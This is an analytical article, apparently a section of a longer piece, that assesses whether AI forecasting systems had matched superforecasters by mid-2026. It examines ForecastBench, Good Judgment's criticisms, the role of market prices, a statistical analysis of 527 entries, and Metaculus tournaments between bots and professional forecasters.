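FRI also asked people for their own estimates through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy research, and superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the results FRI published on 23 February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

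In its summary of the survey, FRI refers to AI systems that "beat" the superforecasters' benchmark, so a difference too small to be significant would not count. The July announcement therefore doesn't prove any of the three medians wrong. One superforecaster who took part called beating the benchmark "a much higher bar" than being competitive, and expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI. Others gave an early date but thought the event would mean little. Still, the medians look late. At FRI's estimated rate, a gap of 0.010 in mid-May 2026 would close by about the end of the year, and AI progress would have to slow sharply for the superforecasters to stay ahead until 2028, let alone 2033.

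Superforecasters don't usually expect faster AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which describes the previous wave of the survey, from late 2025, notes that experts tend to predict more progress when the two groups disagree. In that wave, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant only five problems out of 15, but FRI had previously found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. A month before the panel's parity forecasts appeared, FRI's trend line projected equal scores in November 2026, more than a year earlier than even the superforecasters'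 median.

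## Does the July 2026 result show that AI forecasts as well as superforecasters?

The July 2026 result covers only a narrow kind of forecasting. The best AI systems have probably matched a small group of superforecasters on ForecastBench's yes/no questions, and both groups saw a market price before answering half of them. It is still unclear whether AI would do as well without a price, or on questions about the distant future.

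The remaining difference in scores hardly matters here. Harford's October 2026 column, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives overall indices of 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI systems, a gap of less than 0.001 in Brier score. The dispute is about what the comparison measures. The main critic, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' services, but anyone can check most of its objections against FRI's published design.

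### The age of the human forecasts

Good Judgment objects that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from a single round in July 2024. FRI scores the superforecasters only on the questions they answered in that round, which were about events after July 2024. A system entered in 2026 has more recent information, but its questions are also about later events, so the later date gives it no advantage.

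The age of the superforecasters' forecasts matters because the comparison depends entirely on FRI's difficulty adjustment. For example, if the platforms' prices have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by a given margin is harder now, and the comparison on market questions understates the LLMs' skill. If prices have become less accurate, the comparison overstates the LLMs' skill. Nobody has measured whether the prices have become more or less accurate.

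Good Judgment also points out that developers now know the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024. The templates don't reveal the answers, but developers can spend months working out how best to forecast share prices or conflict counts, and some of that improvement won't carry over to other subjects.

Bastani and colleagues noted that superforecasters may also have improved since 2024, partly by using LLMs. Any gains from LLMs wouldn't affect a comparison between AI and unaided people, but they would matter to a client choosing between an AI system and a team of superforecasters, because the team would now probably use AI too.

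### How the superforecasters worked

According to Good Judgment, the 2024 forecasts came from superforecasters "working largely alone, with minimal updating". It cites a randomized trial from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind superforecasting, in which teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment's smallest commissions use at least 16 superforecasters per question, about twice ForecastBench's average of eight. Red teams look for flaws in their forecasts, and the superforecasters revise them when news arrives.

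The complaint about time pressure is partly justified. The 39 superforecasters gave eight answers to each of 200 questions, which is about 1,600 answers in total, or 41 per person. They had nine days, so each answered four or five questions a day, and many questions asked for probabilities at several dates. The claim that they worked "largely alone" is less accurate, because FRI let them see and discuss one another's forecasts for about half of the nine days.

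ForecastBench doesn't test how well forecasters update their predictions, a skill that superforecasters use in practice. This doesn't favour either side, because the LLMs and the superforecasters both get only one attempt at each question.

FRI's use of the group's median forecast, on the other hand, helps the superforecasters, because individual errors partly cancel out in a median. A typical superforecaster working alone would probably score lower than 68.9, although Harford describes that as the typical superforecaster's score. The best AI systems may already forecast better than a typical superforecaster working alone.

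The AI systems pool forecasts too. xAI averages eight attempts by one model, and Cassi combines several models. Repeated attempts by one model tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging them probably helps less than averaging different people. The human score in the July comparison is better than one superforecaster's and probably worse than a full Good Judgment team's.

### Questions that favour data lookup

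FRI considers market questions more important because dataset questions suit LLMs. Good Judgment replies that many market questions are really dataset questions. Its two examples, both from FRI's footnotes, are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

Past data clearly provide most of the forecast for the temperature question, and past scoring rates provide much of it for the football question. Past data help less in forecasting a coup or a peace agreement, because few past cases resemble it closely. This difference matters more than whether a question can be settled from a sports database or a climate record, since almost any well-defined question can be settled from some such record.

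Some participants in FRI's February 2026 expert survey made the same criticism. According to Good Judgment, they wrote that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where AI benefits from access to data, and that AI is weaker on geopolitics, where data are sparse.

But access to data can't fully explain the July result. In 2024 the superforecasters beat the best LLM on dataset questions by 0.020 in Brier score, even though these questions already suited LLMs. LLMs have since become much better at them, partly because they now have search and data tools.

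A second limitation of the market questions is that many were nearly settled when the forecasters saw them. Dominus found that half had a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Forecasters can usually do well on those questions by agreeing with the market, and they have little room to show better judgment.

The time horizons also differ. Cassi's entry dates from 10 May 2026, so by the July announcement FRI could have scored it only on outcomes from roughly the first two months. The superforecasters' score includes outcomes up to two years after they made their forecasts. FRI's adjustment assumes that distant events are harder to predict by the same amount for people and LLMs. If LLMs are relatively better at short-range forecasts, the July comparison favours them.

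ForecastBench also leaves out much of what Good Judgment sells. Most of the company's clients want probabilities for a range of outcomes, with reasons, and many need help deciding what to ask. In Good Judgment's own trials, LLMs wrote questions that relied on data that did not exist or had ambiguous rules for deciding the answer. The company wrote in July that it had not found LLMs equal to superforecasters in its client work either, but it called the sample small and gave no figures.

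### Luck among hundreds of entries

Good Judgment quotes a survey participant who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". On any leaderboard, if twenty equally good systems take part, the luckiest will come first, and its score will overstate its skill. ForecastBench has several hundred entries, so the leader's score is probably somewhat too good.

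Luck is a less convincing explanation for the whole July result, since systems from three companies were close to the superforecasters. Cassi has also done well in other contests. It came sixth of 173 in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament for AI systems, according to *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). On 20 August, it was fourth in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AI systems, according to a ranking that de Neufville reproduces. Cassi may have used different versions of its system in these contests, but good results on separate sets of questions are unlikely to be luck alone.

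### How much of the score comes from market prices?

GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a model mostly copying the market price it was given. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

A system with web access can look up a more recent market price, which is better than copying an older one. FRI can't easily prevent this, and outside teams don't have to publish their prompts.

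Cassi uses the market price more selectively, to review its own forecasts that are far from that price. Bastani and colleagues reported in January 2026 that this step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. If that figure is for the overall score, like the others in their post, the improvement on market questions was nearly 0.02, because the step doesn't affect dataset questions. FRI hasn't published a similar figure for the system that led in July.

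A system that uses market prices can still add useful information of its own. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an LLM system that was slightly less accurate than the market consensus, but combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better results than the consensus alone.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two events both occur. The market had given them probabilities of 90% and 50%, for an average Brier score of 0.130. An LLM had given them 50% and 86%, for a slightly worse score of 0.135. Averaging the two forecasts for each event gives 70% and 68%, which score 0.096, because each set of forecasts reflected information that the other lacked.

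To measure how much the supplied price helped, Dominus compared FRI's runs of the same models on the same questions with and without it. The price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 index points. The table shows those runs beside the leading scores.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRI's plain models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| FRI's plain models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
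| Supplied price, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The plain models did little better than answering 50% every time when they weren't given the market price, and when they were, they did worse than if they had just copied it. These models had no search tools, so the table can't show how Cassi would do without a price. But 70.9 is a much better baseline than 50 for judging scores on market questions, and by that standard both Cassi and the superforecasters added something beyond the price.

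The superforecasters saw market prices too, because FRI gave them the price on all 90 of their market questions. They used these prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Seeing prices therefore gave Cassi no special advantage. It could also search the web for newer ones, but the superforecasters presumably could too in 2024. It is still unknown how either would do on questions that no market covers, and nobody has published a comparison of superforecasters with a leading AI system in which neither had access to prices.

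### The analysis of 527 entries

Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, also tested whether any entry beat the market. The analysis covers 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. For each entry, Dominus repeatedly drew random samples from its questions to estimate how much the entry's average margin over the market could vary by chance. After a correction for running 527 tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

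The test uses FRI's difficulty-adjusted score, which measures forecasts against the market price on the due date. Dominus's description of it as a comparison with the earlier price that forecasters saw isn't quite right. The due-date price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 on 3,175 resolved questions, against 0.0843 for the earlier price. A forecaster who copied the earlier price exactly would therefore trail by about 0.008 and could count as significantly worse. Probably fewer than 442 entries were significantly worse than the earlier price.

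A simpler count avoids this problem, although it doesn't account for chance. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than a forecaster who copied the supplied price.

Cassi and the superforecaster median came closest to beating the due-date price in the main test, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. A single outstanding entry among 527 would need a p-value of about 0.0001 to pass the correction. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If none of them had any real advantage, chance alone would put about two significantly ahead on an uncorrected test, which is the number Dominus found.

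Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are still fair for the superforecasters and Cassi, because FRI and Good Judgment had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. The argument is weaker for Cassi, because FRI singled it out for being in the lead, and that lead rested largely on the same resolved questions that Dominus then tested. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 therefore makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

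An entry can have a real advantage over the market and still fail the corrected test. Judging by the width of their confidence interval, the superforecasters would have needed a lead of about 0.032 on their 57 questions to pass, which means a Brier score about a third lower than the market's 0.100. Their actual lead was 0.017, and the test would probably miss a real advantage of that size.

None of this contradicts parity between the AI systems and the superforecasters, because Dominus compared each group with the market, not with the other group. Cassi's margin over the market was only 0.005 larger than the superforecasters', so the two could be equally good whether both truly beat the market or only match it.

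Parts of the analysis are easy to check against FRI's published numbers. For example, Dominus's margins for Cassi and the superforecasters reproduce their indices on the leaderboard. Checking the 442 and the p-values would require rerunning the analysis, and Dominus links the code and data needed to do so. The method treats questions as independent, but several may depend on the same war or election, so Dominus's intervals are probably too narrow.

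### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The Metaculus comparison avoids several of these problems because both sides answer the same questions at nearly the same time. In spring 2026, Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with ten AI bots on 99 questions. The professionals had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

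Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not help a bot get onto the team. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members'. The score on a question is:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

If the bots gave an event a 60% chance and the professionals gave it 50%, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.6/0.5), or about +18, if the event happened. They would score 100 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about −22, if it did not.

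On this scale, the bots' average of −20.03 in spring 2025 means they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. By summer 2026, their average was −0.26, which corresponds to a probability only about 0.3% lower.

As with ForecastBench, a difference this small doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for spring 2026 ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer, which implies a wider interval, from about −7 to 6, so either team could have had a modest real advantage. But a gap as large as the one in spring 2025 is very unlikely, and the improvement since then can't come from an ageing human baseline or from FRI's difficulty adjustment.

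In July 2026, Good Judgment cited the Metaculus comparison as evidence for human forecasters, noting that the professionals had won every season "by a large margin". In September, Metaculus published the spring result, which was much closer. Good Judgment would find this harder to dismiss than ForecastBench's results because it had also praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh.

Metaculus's comparison of bots with professional forecasters also has limits. Metaculus picks the professionals for their record on its platform and the clarity of their reasoning, so they aren't necessarily superforecasters. The questions resolve within a few months, so they can't test long-range forecasting. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, but both groups may still find market prices for similar events.

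The bots' result also depends on combining good systems, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far below the top ten. The best individual professionals still beat every individual bot, so the Metaculus evidence for parity is stronger for a selected team of bots than for any single bot.

The spring results by question type give some support to the view that AI does best with numbers. The bots scored +3.47 on questions that asked for a number, −2.51 on yes/no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions. But there were only 27 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions, and Wilson warns against relying on such small samples. A year earlier the bots had done worse than the professionals on all three types, scoring −23.2 on numerical questions.
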